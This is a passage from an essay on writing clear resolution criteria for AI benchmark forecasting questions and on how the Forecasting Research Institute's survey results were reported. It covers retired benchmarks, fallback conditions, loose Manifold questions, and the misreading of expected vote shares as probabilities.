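Annulling questions can also distort the record, because testers may drop a benchmark when models become too good at it, as Vals AI did with LiveCodeBench. If every such question were annulled, the questions left to score would mostly be about benchmarks where progress was slow, and cautious forecasters would look better than they should. A fairer clause would resolve the question to the last published score if the testers retire the benchmark for being too easy. That score will be high, though it may be a few points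 too low.

### Unread criteria, missing results and loose questions

Many forecasters won't read a page of conditions. In a discussion of a 2026 forecasting contest on Astral Codex Ten, a reader asked where to find the criteria for a question about an AI-created song. The reader's estimates ran from 80% to 5% depending on what counted. Another reader explained that the full text was one click away, some way down the page.

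The best remedy is a plain summary above the full criteria. For the latest-set version, it could read, "Best score on the newest quarter's Hard problems, with one attempt and no tools. Old scores do not count." Writers can also shorten the criteria by referring to a tester's published methods. For example, Epoch AI publishes the whole prompt for FrontierMath, including the limit of one million tokens per problem and the requirement that the model submit its answer after 660,000. A question can adopt these settings in one sentence, as long as it gives their date or accepts later changes. Before publishing, a writer could show a few people an invented table like the one above and ask them to resolve the question. If they disagree, the summary or the criteria need more work.

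Strict conditions can exclude every result. If nobody in the invented example had tested model B on the newest set without tools, the latest-set version of the question would have had no answer, although model C had scored 38%. A writer can specify which condition to drop first if no result meets them all. If the condition on cut-offs is dropped first, the answer is 38%, with a note that the model may have seen some of the problems. Forecasters then have to predict which conditions will apply as well as the score, but this matters little if the fallback score is likely to be close to the strict one. Dropping the limit on attempts would be worse, because it could change the answer by tens of points.

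A question with few conditions may come closer to what people want to know. One trader in the FrontierMath argument on Manifold reasoned that AI systems matter more than the models inside them, since better software around a model can make it far more useful. Another compared OpenAI's test to a school exam taken with unlimited time and ten tries, which would give a score nobody could compare with anyone else's. Both have a point. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* is broad by design. It accepts "any fully-automated computer method" and counts blog posts among credible reports, and it is a sensible way to ask whether computers can solve such problems by any means.

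Manifold's *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025*, which resolved to Anthropic, is loose in another way, because it relies on the labs' own press releases. Those are adequate for determining which company can announce the highest score, but not which has the best model.

Loose criteria cause the most error when forecasters extrapolate from a baseline, because the old and new scores may come from different conditions. They matter less for a yes-or-no question about a distant milestone, where a few points rarely decide the answer. In a panel survey like the Forecasting Research Institute's, asking two questions would often be worth the extra time. Panelists would forecast the best score with one attempt and no tools on the newest set, and then the highest score anyone reports on any set under any conditions. In the invented example, the answers are 25% and 71%. If a panelist forecast 20%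 and 70%, readers could see that the panelist expected a large gain from tools, repeated attempts and a choice of sets. Given only the vague question, the same panelist might have answered anything from 20% to 70%.

### Reporting the forecast

Good criteria don't help readers who see only the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's phrase for the Wave 4 median, "SOTA accuracy of 14% in 2026", fits both the best-ever and the latest-set rule. A more informative sentence would give the rule and the starting point: "The median expert expected the highest score on any one quarter's Hard problems to be 14% by the end of 2026, when the record stood at about 7%." If a survey didn't specify the attempts or tools allowed, its report should mention that too.

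The institute's next survey drew a similar complaint. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the institute's post described superforecasters as the most optimistic group about AI forecasting. Their median date for an AI system to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, was 2028, versus 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The post left out the full report's caveat that the human score is from 2024, many questions depend on access to data, and AI systems get multiple attempts. One respondent reasoned that, given enough evaluations, some system would beat the human score by chance.

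Good Judgment's complaint is fair, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in playing down AI's progress. An early date can mean that a forecaster expects AI to become very good at forecasting, or just expects a lucky result among many. The post mentioned that people disagree about the milestone's significance, but not that the benchmark's design was part of the reason.

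A more serious reporting error concerned the panel's first survey, which described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

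The survey had instead asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Readers pointed out two problems with the report.

First, it left out the words "best match". Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. An expert who expected less progress would still have had to choose "slow", because it was the lowest option. The 28% therefore covered every future closer to the slow scenario than to the other two, including those with almost no progress.

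The second problem was that an expected share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average share of 23%, but the first sees no chance that most panelists will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance. If the second expert gave a median instead of an average, the answer would be zero.

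By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report's wording to state that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. One of the report's writers had defended the question's format, which lets the institute reward accurate forecasts even though no objective source will announce whether progress was "rapid". That is a reasonable motive for asking about votes, but nobody can convert the 23% into a probability of rapid progress without knowing how sure each expert was about the vote.
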